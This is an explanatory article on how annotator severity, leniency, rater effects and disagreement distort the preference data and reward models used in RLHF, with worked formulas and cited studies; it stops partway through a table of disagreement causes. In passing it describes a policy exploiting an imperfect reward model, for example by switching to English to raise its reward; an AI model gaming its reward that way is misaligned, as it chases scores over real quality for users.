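# How annotator severity and disagreement bias the preference data used to train reward models

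## What are preference data, and how do raters differ?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities, such as helpfulness or good phrasing, that nobody can write down as a rule but that people recognise when comparing two answers. These judgements are called preference data, and the people who supply them are called annotators. For the best-known models, annotators are mostly professional workers following written instructions.

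*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow requests. Second, they collect human judgements and use them to train a reward model, another network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Third, they optimise the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

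### One prompt, from question to policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) follows one example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that as of its last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The person prefers GPT-4's answer.

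Each record in the dataset contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. When a chosen GPT-4 answer is more accurate, longer and more cautious than the rejected one, the record doesn't show which of these differences led the rater to choose it.

During training the reward model scores both answers, and each update pushes the chosen one up relative to the rejected one. After many such pairs it can score answers that no human has judged. The policy then generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Liu and colleagues write the goal as maximising

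expected reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and τ sets how heavily that distance counts. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to move anywhere will find answers that score well without being any good. There is also a cruder alternative, best-of-n: sample n answers and return the one with the highest score. No annotator takes part in this last step under either approach.

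### Ratings, comparisons and the loss for each

Annotators give judgements in two main formats, ratings and pairwise comparisons. A rating is a score for one answer on a fixed scale. Lambert's example scale runs from 1, for an answer that is incorrect or unhelpful, to 5, for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. A pairwise comparison is a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Annotators can sometimes also call a tie or indicate how much better one answer is ("slightly better", "much better"). Developers mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information, though some strong reward models were trained on ratings.

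Each format leads to its own loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For ratings the usual choice is squared error:

loss = (reward − human score)²

If the annotator gave the answer a 2, training moves the model's reward for that answer towards 2. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) train one family of reward models this way on 5-point scores. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) do nearly the same with a 7-point scale, after mapping both the scores and the model's output to the range from 0 to 1.

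For comparisons there is no target number, only a winner. The standard solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising

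loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores both answers equally, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the update will be large. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change these results, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Comparisons therefore determine the gap between two answers' scores but not the overall level of the scores.

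Even when annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer, developers commonly keep only which answer they preferred. Meta made an exception for Llama 2, subtracting a margin inside the σ in the loss so that a strongly preferred answer needed a larger reward gap over the rejected one. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains shrank with scale. Wang and colleagues instead multiply the loss by the preference strength, so a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better". In their tests, this beat the margin version.

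Ratings can be turned into comparisons by pairing a higher-scored answer with a lower-scored one, but the results can differ from the preferences annotators give directly. Bansal and colleagues collected both formats independently for the same answers, and the two disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure overstates the conflict because it counts a tie in one format and a slight preference in the other as a mismatch. Wang and colleagues, whose annotators rated both answers just before comparing them, found a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in helpfulness scores and the preference. Yet among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is coarse, so two answers can both deserve a 3 even when one is clearly better.

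### Rater effects

A rater effect is a systematic pattern in an annotator's scores that comes from the annotator and not from the output. The term is from educational testing. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, traces concern about these effects to an 1890 paper by Francis Edgeworth on the element of chance in competitive examinations.

Suppose most annotators would score five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first four effects below are visible in one annotator's scores for those answers. Detecting halo requires scores on several criteria, and detecting drift requires scores collected over time.

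| Effect | What the annotator does | Example on a 1 to 5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Scores lower than others for equal quality | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Leniency | Scores higher than others for equal quality | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 |
| Centrality | Uses mainly the middle of the scale | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| Extremity | Uses mainly the ends of the scale | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 |
| Halo | Lets one impression colour every criterion | A charming but wrong answer gets 5 for style and 5 for accuracy |
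| Drift | Changes standard over time | An answer worth a 4 in the morning gets a 3 by evening |

Eckes writes that severity and its opposite, leniency, are generally considered the most pervasive and damaging of these effects. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that centrality compresses the differences between systems, so that a good model and a mediocre one look alike, while extremity exaggerates them. Uto (2022) notes in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* that drift appears when people grade for hours or days on end. Some graders stay consistent throughout, while others change gradually.

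A single number may not capture a person's severity, because severity can vary with the type of question. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyses human scores of an AI agent, collected in fortnightly batches. Annotators differed in severity mainly on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether an event had happened, such as the video freezing. One annotator could be strict on the graded questions and lenient about flagging outright failures. Differences between batches, which include every change in the agent itself, explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the annotators' identities raised that to 16.2%. These percentages come from one evaluation programme and may not hold elsewhere.

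Testing organisations have had decades to learn how to manage differences between raters. They employ very large pools of graders, train them, calibrate them against a rubric, and keep many of them for years. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research in which large rater effects were uncommon in such pools. However, *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* lists many studies, most of them on essay scoring, that found some graders substantially more severe or lenient than the rest. Both findings can be true, because a few harsh graders among thousands barely change the overall results, even though they affect the students they grade. AI developers often recruit annotators from crowdsourcing sites or for short projects, and the pools can be small. Only fifteen people supplied the summary ratings that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed.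 In a group of that size, two or three unusual raters can account for a good share of the data.

### Habit, error and preference

Everything in the table above is a scoring habit that recurs across an annotator's ratings. Annotators also make random errors. They misread the prompt, click the wrong button or get tired, and would answer differently on a second look. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) treats accuracy versus randomness as a separate dimension from harshness versus leniency and centrality versus extremism, so a harsh annotator can be consistent and one who is fair on average can be erratic.

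Annotators also want different things from a response. One careful annotator likes GPT-4's advice to check a recent source, while another, equally careful, finds it tiresome. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "Two reasonable annotators may disagree." Neither has made a mistake or scored oddly.

A rough way to write this down is

score = quality + habit + preference + error

One label gives one equation with four unknowns. A score of 2 might come from a poor answer, a decent answer rated by a harsh annotator, a decent answer in a style this annotator dislikes, or a misclick, and the label alone is not enough to tell which. Centrality does not quite fit a plain sum, since it compresses scores instead of shifting them, but it presents the same difficulty.

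Separating habit, random error and preference takes more data, and a different kind for each. To estimate habit, an analyst needs the same annotator to score many outputs that other people have also scored. The many-facet Rasch model, the standard statistical tool for this, uses these data. Random error shows up when an annotator judges the same output twice and gives two different answers. Preference shows up as a pattern tied to content, such as when an annotator repeatedly marks down long answers but scores short ones much as others do.

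That last case shows that whether a tendency counts as habit or preference depends partly on what developers decide annotators are for. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* contrasts testing organisations, which intend their essay graders to behave like "scoring machines", with medical assessment, where raters behave like independent experts. Developers who ask whether an answer is factually accurate want something close to a scoring machine, and a dislike of long answers is a bias to remove. If they ask which of two poems is better, they want the annotator's own taste.

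Comparisons have the same ambiguity. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Annotators may habitually favor the answer they read last, or the second answers may really have been better because stronger models happened to write more of them. Wang and colleagues mention both explanations and do not settle on one. Showing each pair in both orders would help to decide between them.

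If all annotators become stricter together, scores fall just as they would if the system had got worse, and even a large amount of data can't show which happened. *Reliability of AI Agents* therefore has to assume that the annotators did not all become stricter together.

Distinguishing raters' habits, random errors and preferences matters because the remedies conflict. An analyst can subtract a habit from a rater's scores and reduce random error by averaging over more labels. But averaging can misrepresent preferences. If two people give a terse answer a 5 and two give it a 1, the mean is 3, which matches none of their opinions.

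### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people agree by luck. Say two annotators judge the same 100 pairs and agree on 70. One picks the first answer 60 times and the other picks it 70 times. If both were choosing at random at those rates, they would both pick the first answer in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases and both pick the second in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so chance alone yields 54% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the annotators actually fill:

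κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. The 70% agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5, which makes little sense on a rating scale. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

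weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators score the same four outputs. One gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other gives 1, 2, 3, 4. They rank the outputs identically, so they would choose the same winner in any comparison. Yet their percentage agreement is zero. Chance agreement is 19%, so Cohen's kappa is −0.23. The average squared gap between their scores is 1, compared with 3.5 expected by chance, so the quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71. The correlation between their scores is 1. The four measures give these different results even though the annotators differ only in severity, with one scoring every output a point lower.

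Eckes separates measures of consensus, such as exact agreement and kappa, from measures of consistency, such as correlation, and warns that they can lead to contradictory conclusions on the same data. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives an example in which twelve AI models scored Brazilian exam essays. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1000.

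Kappa also depends on how the scores are distributed. For factual accuracy, the annotators in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's data agreed exactly on 68.5% of double-scored summaries, but the quadratic weighted kappa was only 0.50. Most summaries had received 7 out of 7, so agreement by chance was already likely. Filtering can make a dataset cleaner and raise its kappa without changing any annotator's judgment. Wang and colleagues' kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after they removed outlying labels and dropped the pairs on which annotators were split.

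Agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that their labels are right. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well, but their scores bunched at the lenient end and showed a halo effect. Two annotators who are both fooled by a confident wrong answer will also agree, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn to score that answer highly.

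## When does a harsh or lenient annotator change what a reward model learns?

A constant difference in severity between annotators may never reach the reward model, or it may turn a ranking upside down, depending mostly on who judged what. A simple model of a rating makes the conditions exact. Annotator j's score for an answer is

s = a_j × q + b_j + error

where q is the answer's quality, b_j is the annotator's leniency (negative for a harsh annotator) and a_j is how far the annotator stretches the scale. An annotator with a_j = 1 moves one point for each point of quality. With a_j = 0.5 the scores bunch together, as in centrality, and with a_j = 2 they spread towards the ends, as in extremity.

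### When severity cancels

Suppose annotator j scores two answers to the same prompt, A and B. Subtract one score from the other and b_j disappears:

s_A − s_B = a_j × (q_A − q_B) + (error_A − error_B)

An annotator who scores every answer one point lower doesn't change the difference between two answers' scores, so the same answer is still preferred. This also holds when the annotator picks the better answer without writing down scores, because the choice depends on the same difference.

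Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give a more general version. They let bias depend on the annotator, the prompt and the response, and assume that the annotator picks whichever response has the higher sum of true value and bias. Only the difference between the two biases can then affect the choice, so a bias that is the same for both responses has no effect, however large it is. To derive the Bradley-Terry model, Sun and colleagues assume that this difference follows a standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair of responses. That distribution is centred on zero, so the assumption rules out any bias that annotators share towards one kind of response.

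Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any choice either, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If harsh annotators happen to rate every answer to one prompt, a reward model trained on ratings may score all of those answers a point too low, but their order stays the same. The best policy also stays the same, because every answer to that prompt loses the same point and the KL penalty doesn't change.

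The shared offset does matter when someone uses the reward as an absolute score. Wang and colleagues recommend rating-trained reward models for filtering training data, because a developer can keep every answer above a fixed threshold. Such a filter would remove a larger share of the answers to prompts that went to harsh annotators. Rewards learned from comparisons don't support a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues' best model gave rewards between −33.5 and about 2.7 on a standard test set, and an answer with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

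### Stretching the scale

As long as a_j is positive, the better answer still scores higher on average, but the margin grows or shrinks. If A has a quality of 4.0 and B has 3.5, an annotator with a_j = 2 puts them a full point apart and one with a_j = 0.5 puts them a quarter of a point apart. Suppose both annotators also make random errors of the same size, and the difference between two errors follows the standard logistic distribution. Then

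P(annotator j prefers A) = σ(a_j × (q_A − q_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the quality gap multiplied by a_j. For two answers one point apart, the annotator who stretches the scale prefers the better one 88% of the time, and the annotator who compresses it does so 62% of the time.

Nobody could tell a compressed scale from a noisy judge by the choices alone, because the choices depend only on the ratio of the stretch to the size of the error. In Sun and colleagues' version, the noise level divides the quality gap in the same place where a_j multiplies it. A habit of giving 1s and 5s therefore may not carry over into comparisons. If an annotator forms an ordinary impression of each answer and exaggerates only when turning it into a number, the error grows along with the gap and the choices stay the same.

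A standard reward model does not include a_j. With equal numbers of choices from these two annotators, it would fit a preference rate of about 75%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. It would rank the responses correctly, but the gap would fall between the gaps implied by each annotator's choices alone.

A reward model can still misrank answers that nobody compared directly. For example, a third answer, C, might have a quality of 3.0. Annotators who compress the scale (a_j = 0.5) compare A with C and prefer A 62% of the time. Annotators who stretch it (a_j = 2) compare B with C and prefer B 73% of the time. A reward model that fits both rates puts A half a point above C and B a full point above C. It therefore wrongly ranks B above A, even though each group usually preferred the better answer in its pair. Sun and colleagues note that developers usually compare each response with only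 one other, so the reward model has to infer most rankings indirectly, from similar cases.

The margin, or reward gap between two answers, also affects the policy. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to order answers correctly. But reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also responds to the size of the gap, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ. The ideal policy multiplies the original policy's odds of A over B by e^(gap/τ). With τ at 0.5, a gap of 0.5 raises the odds 2.7 times and a gap of 1.0 raises them 7.4 times. If annotators spread their scores further apart on medical questions than on poetry, the policy will change more on the medical questions. Raj (2026) proves in *PEBS* that correcting each annotator's offset and slope doesn't change the order of answers as long as the slopes are positive,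 so any benefit must come from changes to the margins.

### A reversal in two ratings

Take the same two answers, A with a quality of 4.0 and B with 3.5, on a 1 to 5 scale that allows decimals. To keep the arithmetic clean, nobody makes random errors and everyone has a_j = 1. A harsh annotator (b_j = −1) scores only A and gives it 3.0. A lenient annotator (b_j = +0.5) scores only B and gives it 4.0. The worse answer now leads by a full point, because with two different annotators

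s_A − s_B = (q_A − q_B) + (b_1 − b_2) = 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0

A reward model trained on those two scores would learn to rank B above A. Converting the scores into a comparison wouldn't help, because B would still win.

| Who scores | Score for A | Score for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh scores A, lenient scores B | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Harsh (−1) scores both | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Lenient (+0.5) scores both | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
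| Average when both score both | 3.75 | 3.25 | 0.5 |
| Very lenient (+1.5) scores both | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average of all three | 4.17 | 3.83 | 0.33 |

If both annotators score both answers, both averages are a quarter of a point too low, but the gap between them is still 0.5. If the lenient annotator skips A, however, A's average falls to 3.0 while B's stays at 3.25, and the ranking is wrong again.

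The very lenient annotator causes a different problem. By the formula, A should get 5.5 and B should get 5.0, but the scale stops at 5, so both get a 5. Including these scores shrinks the gap to 0.33. Knowing the annotator's exact leniency wouldn't recover the difference, because subtracting 1.5 from each score gives 3.5 for both, which is right for B but too low for A. This will happen most often where most answers are good, as in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's factual-accuracy scores. Comparisons avoid the problem, because an annotator who would give both answers a 5 can still say which is better.

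### Who judges which answers

Splitting a pair between two annotators does less damage when the assignment is random. Every answer then has the same chance of being rated by a harsh annotator, and over a large dataset the offsets average out to a constant that all answers share. In a small dataset, they add considerable noise. Suppose annotators' leniency is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, and two different annotators rate answers whose true gap is also half a point. Even without any random error, the worse answer gets the higher rating in about 24% of such pairs, whereas this never happens if one annotator rates both answers.

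When harsher annotators are systematically assigned to certain answers, collecting more data the same way won't remove the resulting bias. Suppose one team rates every answer from model X, and a harsher team rates every answer from model Y. Because the teams' severity differs in step with the source of the answers, a reward model trained on the ratings will learn to mark down whatever distinguishes Y's writing. More ratings from the same two teams would only make the estimate of a false difference more precise.

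Developers have good reasons to assign annotators by topic or language, because a medical question needs somebody with medical knowledge and a Spanish answer needs somebody who reads Spanish. If the same people rate every answer to a prompt, their severity shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. But severity can distort the ranking when answers to the same prompt go to different annotators because of a feature such as language. If strict annotators rate the Spanish answers and lenient ones rate the English answers, a reward model could learn to prefer English. A policy talking to a bilingual user could then raise its reward by switching to English.

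A network trained on ratings also doesn't store a separate offset for each prompt. It learns to predict the low scores on medical prompts from whatever features of the text correlate with them. If one of these features is advice to see a doctor, the network may also penalize that advice on prompts where only some of the answers contain it.

Comparing answers to different prompts weakens the protection further. Sun and colleagues favour such comparisons and find no inherent advantage in limiting annotators to two responses to the same prompt. If one annotator judges both answers, a constant leniency still cancels. But an annotator who is strict about code and lenient about poems will tend to favour a poem over code, a bias that would cancel between two poems. Sun and colleagues' theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that differences in bias follow the same zero-centred distribution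 in every comparison.

### Labels with a cut-off

Many labels record whether something passes a threshold, such as acceptable or not, tied or not, and better or much better. With a pass mark of 3.75 in the worked example, an unbiased annotator passes A and fails B. The harsh annotator fails both and the lenient one passes both, so neither annotator's labels show which is better. If the harsh annotator judges A and the lenient one judges B, the labels again favour B, the worse answer.

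*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong et al., 2025) builds a reward model for generated video from labels like these. Annotators watched one video at a time and marked it pass or fail on a criterion such as physical plausibility. The training set contained 250,000 videos from about 20,000 prompts. The researchers paired passing videos with failing ones, often from different prompts, and trained the reward model to prefer the one that passed. If a lenient annotator passed one video and a harsh annotator failed another from a different prompt, the subtraction does not remove the difference in severity. The researchers also paired passing videos with each other as ties, which pulls the rewards for a lenient annotator's borderline passes towards those for a strict annotator's passes.

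Lian and colleagues chose this design because they expected simple, objective questions to produce less disagreement. They had five annotators label a subset both ways, and agreement was 77% on pass or fail but only 55% on comparisons. Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators, was 0.49 for pass/fail and 0.35 for comparisons. Pass/fail labels may therefore be more consistent for spotting visible faults. Still, with a kappa of 0.49, annotators could easily have different pass marks.

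Comparisons can also contain cut-offs for absolute quality. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators no option to call a tie, to discourage fence-sitting, but let them indicate that neither response was valid. A harsh annotator will presumably do this more often, and since Wang and colleagues excluded those annotations, severity could affect which pairs remained in the data. The effect was probably small, because invalid marks and skipped tasks together left fewer than three usable annotations on under 10% of the samples.

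Annotators also apply a cut-off when they rate how strong a preference is. Being equally lenient toward both answers cancels out, but a tendency to rate differences as larger does not. Under Wang and colleagues' weighted loss, an annotator who readily writes "much better" has more influence than one who writes "slightly better". Their guidelines leave less room for this by tying the labels to observable differences. They tell annotators to choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, and "slightly better" when the difference is minor or a matter of taste. Wang and colleagues also average the three most similar annotations for each pair, which limits any one person's influence.

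Even with whole-number ratings, mild and constant harshness can turn a tie into a win, because rounding creates cut-offs between the numbers. Two responses with qualities of 4.0 and 3.6 both round to 4. An annotator who judges every response 0.3 lower would place them at 3.7 and 3.3, which round to 4 and 3.

### Severity that depends on the answer

So far b_j has been a single number for each annotator. If it instead depends on a feature of the answer, having one person judge both answers no longer removes it. Suppose A is an appropriate refusal of a dangerous request, B complies with part of the request, and the annotator takes a point off every refusal. A gets 3.0 instead of 4.0, and B gets 3.5. In a direct comparison, the same annotator would usually choose B.

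Length works the same way but by degrees. If an annotator adds 0.2 points per hundred words and B is 300 words longer, B gains 0.6, which is enough to overturn its half-point deficit. Writing c_j for the points the annotator adds per word, the probability of choosing A becomes

σ((q_A − q_B) + c_j × (length_A − length_B))

If all annotators have the same c, the reward function that best fits their choices is q + c × length. If c varies, annotators who like long answers partly offset those who don't, and the reward's weight on length is close to the pool's average c. Collecting more comparisons from the same pool will not remove the length term.

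Developers sometimes want a reward model to penalize length. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to prefer the shorter answer when two seemed tied in every other respect. A reward model trained on those labels may learn a slight penalty for length, as the researchers intended.

### How far annotators differ in practice

The clearest measurements of these quantities on matched data come from art criticism. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, divided into three categories with 50 paintings and five experts each. Every expert scored each painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, such as composition and brush technique, for a total of 3,750 ratings. After two days' rest, the same experts compared pairs of these paintings and chose a winner or a tie. Each category had 612 pairs, about half of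 those possible, for a total of 45,900 judgements.

The experts used the rating scale differently. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%. Part of the spread in means may come from the paintings, since experts in different categories rated different ones. But the experts had studied reference paintings for each score level before rating and could look at them again at any time. If the whole 1.35-point difference between the highest and lowest means were due to leniency, having those two experts each rate one item in a pair could reverse the pair's order whenever the true gap was smaller than 1.35 points.

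When comparing paintings, experts varied in how often they called a tie, from 0% to 25.7% of the time, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. Every expert also chose the painting labelled A in more than half of cases, from 52.8% to 70.0%. They may have preferred one side of the screen, or the better paintings may have happened to appear there.

Overall, the experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings separately for each expert and measured agreement among the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension.

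Constant leniency can't explain this result. Taking a point off all of one expert's scores doesn't change that expert's ranking, unless scores pile up at the end of the scale, so the measure had already removed constant leniency. A more likely cause is the five-point scale, which produces many ties, particularly for someone who gives 1 or 5 to 81% of the paintings. Another is the greater effort that went into comparisons, which took the experts about 108 hours, while ratings took 7. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. Art specialists judging paintings may also behave differently from annotators reading chatbot answers.

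Ratings did provide an absolute level, which comparisons lacked. Zhao and colleagues placed their comparison-based rankings on the 1 to 5 scale using a few paintings whose scores the experts closely agreed on. They used only paintings from levels 2, 3 and 4 to avoid distortions at the ends of the scale.

### Training on ratings against training on comparisons

If comparisons cancel leniency and ratings don't, reward models trained on comparisons might do better than those trained on ratings. In 2024 Wang and colleagues ran the first matched test, starting both kinds of model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and training them on the same prompts and answers. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

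| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, standard loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then ratings converted to comparisons | 92.9 |

With preference strength included, the two formats performed about equally. Training on one and then the other did slightly better, and real comparisons helped where converted ratings did not. However, the test wasn't designed to detect the harm from severity. The same annotators rated both answers to each prompt, so any leniency applied to both ratings in a pair. The subtraction therefore predicts a near-tie, and the result doesn't show what would happen if different people rated the two answers.

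Ratings did better in a larger comparison on the same data. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 starting models of up to about 10 billion parameters. The rating-trained version scored higher for 37 of them, and by 13 points on average across all 40. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap closes for stronger models, but it was 15.8 points for Gemma-2-9b, one of their two examples.

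This is not evidence that leniency is harmless. The comparison-trained models averaged only 62.5 on a test where guessing gives about 50, and Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability in training them. The researchers used the standard loss without preference strength, and the comparison data left out pairs that annotators couldn't separate. They also tuned the weights of the rating-trained models' different scores on held-out comparisons, which gave those models some comparison data.

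More recently, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined the two formats in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained one network with two outputs, one fitted to comparisons and the other to ratings of several attributes. In their experiments, the ratings made the comparison output harder for a policy to exploit on unfamiliar prompts, and the comparisons made the predicted ratings more accurate. Adding ratings also brings the b_j terms back into training. None of the three studies varied which annotators judged which answers. A direct test of severity would keep the answers and the number of ratings fixed, and change only whether one annotator or two rated each pair.

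## How often do annotators disagree, and why?

Two annotators who compare the same pair of answers agree more often than chance, but sometimes not by much. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues asked people which of two summaries of an online post was better. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that these annotators agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When Stiennon and colleagues judged pairs themselves, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where one model had written both summaries, and about 80% of the easiest, where a person had written one. After discussing their choices, they agreed on about 95%. They may have noticed mistakes during the discussion, or some may have deferred to others.

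Agreement rates therefore depend on the pairs being compared as well as on the annotators. Gooding and Mansoor show two pairs from this dataset, each with 22 votes. Annotators split 11 to 11 on two summaries of a post about a road trip, but all 22 chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. A developer could raise agreement without changing annotators by picking pairs in which one answer is obviously worse.

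Many datasets can't be used to calculate how often annotators disagree. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note that only one annotator judged each prompt in PRISM and in Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. For the Anthropic data, Gooding and Mansoor describe the agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers as poor.

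Zhang, Milli and colleagues built a dataset, Community Alignment, partly to fill this gap. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. But the annotators chose among four answers instead of two, and for the opening prompts, a model wrote three of the four to reflect different values. Both differences should make agreement lower than on ordinary pairs.

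### High agreement after cleaning

Some recent datasets show much higher agreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons of chatbot answers. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, but also the filtering method of HelpSteer2-Preference. They collected three to five judgements on each pair, kept the three closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

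This procedure would raise agreement even among annotators who were guessing. When there are only two options, at least three of any five votes match, so keeping the three that agree most would give perfect agreement if the votes were random. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer3's six-point scale and with fewer than five annotators, but it still raises agreement.

Reviewing ratings also raises agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor had at least two people review every annotation. Reviewers may have corrected mistakes, overruled reasonable minority views, or both.

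Agreement also varies with the subject. Annotators comparing dementia-care dialogues in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) agreed moderately, while those judging persuasive arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) barely agreed. Both studies collected the judgements to evaluate AI systems, not to train reward models. Like the related measure kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, shown in the table, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

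| What annotators judged | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts (2020) | Percentage agreement | 72% |
| Chatbot answers, HelpSteer3, filtered | Weighted kappa | 0.89 |
| Helpfulness, HelpSteer2, before review | Weighted kappa | 0.465 |
| Helpfulness, HelpSteer2, after review | Weighted kappa | 0.706 |
| Dementia-care dialogues | Fleiss's kappa | 0.52 |
| Persuasive arguments | Percentage agreement | 56% |
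| Persuasive arguments | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.118 |

The measured rate of disagreement can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave different verdicts 56% of the time but chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other preferred one of the ideas.

### Contested comparisons

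*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of disagreement in preference data, leaves out mild disagreements. It analysed the individual judgements behind two datasets, including pairs excluded from the published version of HelpSteer2 for high disagreement. It counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. For example, if three annotators slightly prefer A, the pair is contested if a fourth strongly prefers B, but not if the fourth only slightly prefers B.

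MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. By this definition, 39% of its pairs were contested, and the weighted kappa was 0.268. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators. Of these pairs, 24% were contested, and the kappa was 0.389. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

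The two shares aren't directly comparable. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted the ratings to get preferences, treating a one-point gap as slight and a larger gap as significant. An annotator who uses more of the scale may record a two-point gap where a colleague with the same impression records one point, which can be enough to make the pair contested. Equal ratings can also hide a mild disagreement.

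### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why people disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Cause | What annotators differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
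| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
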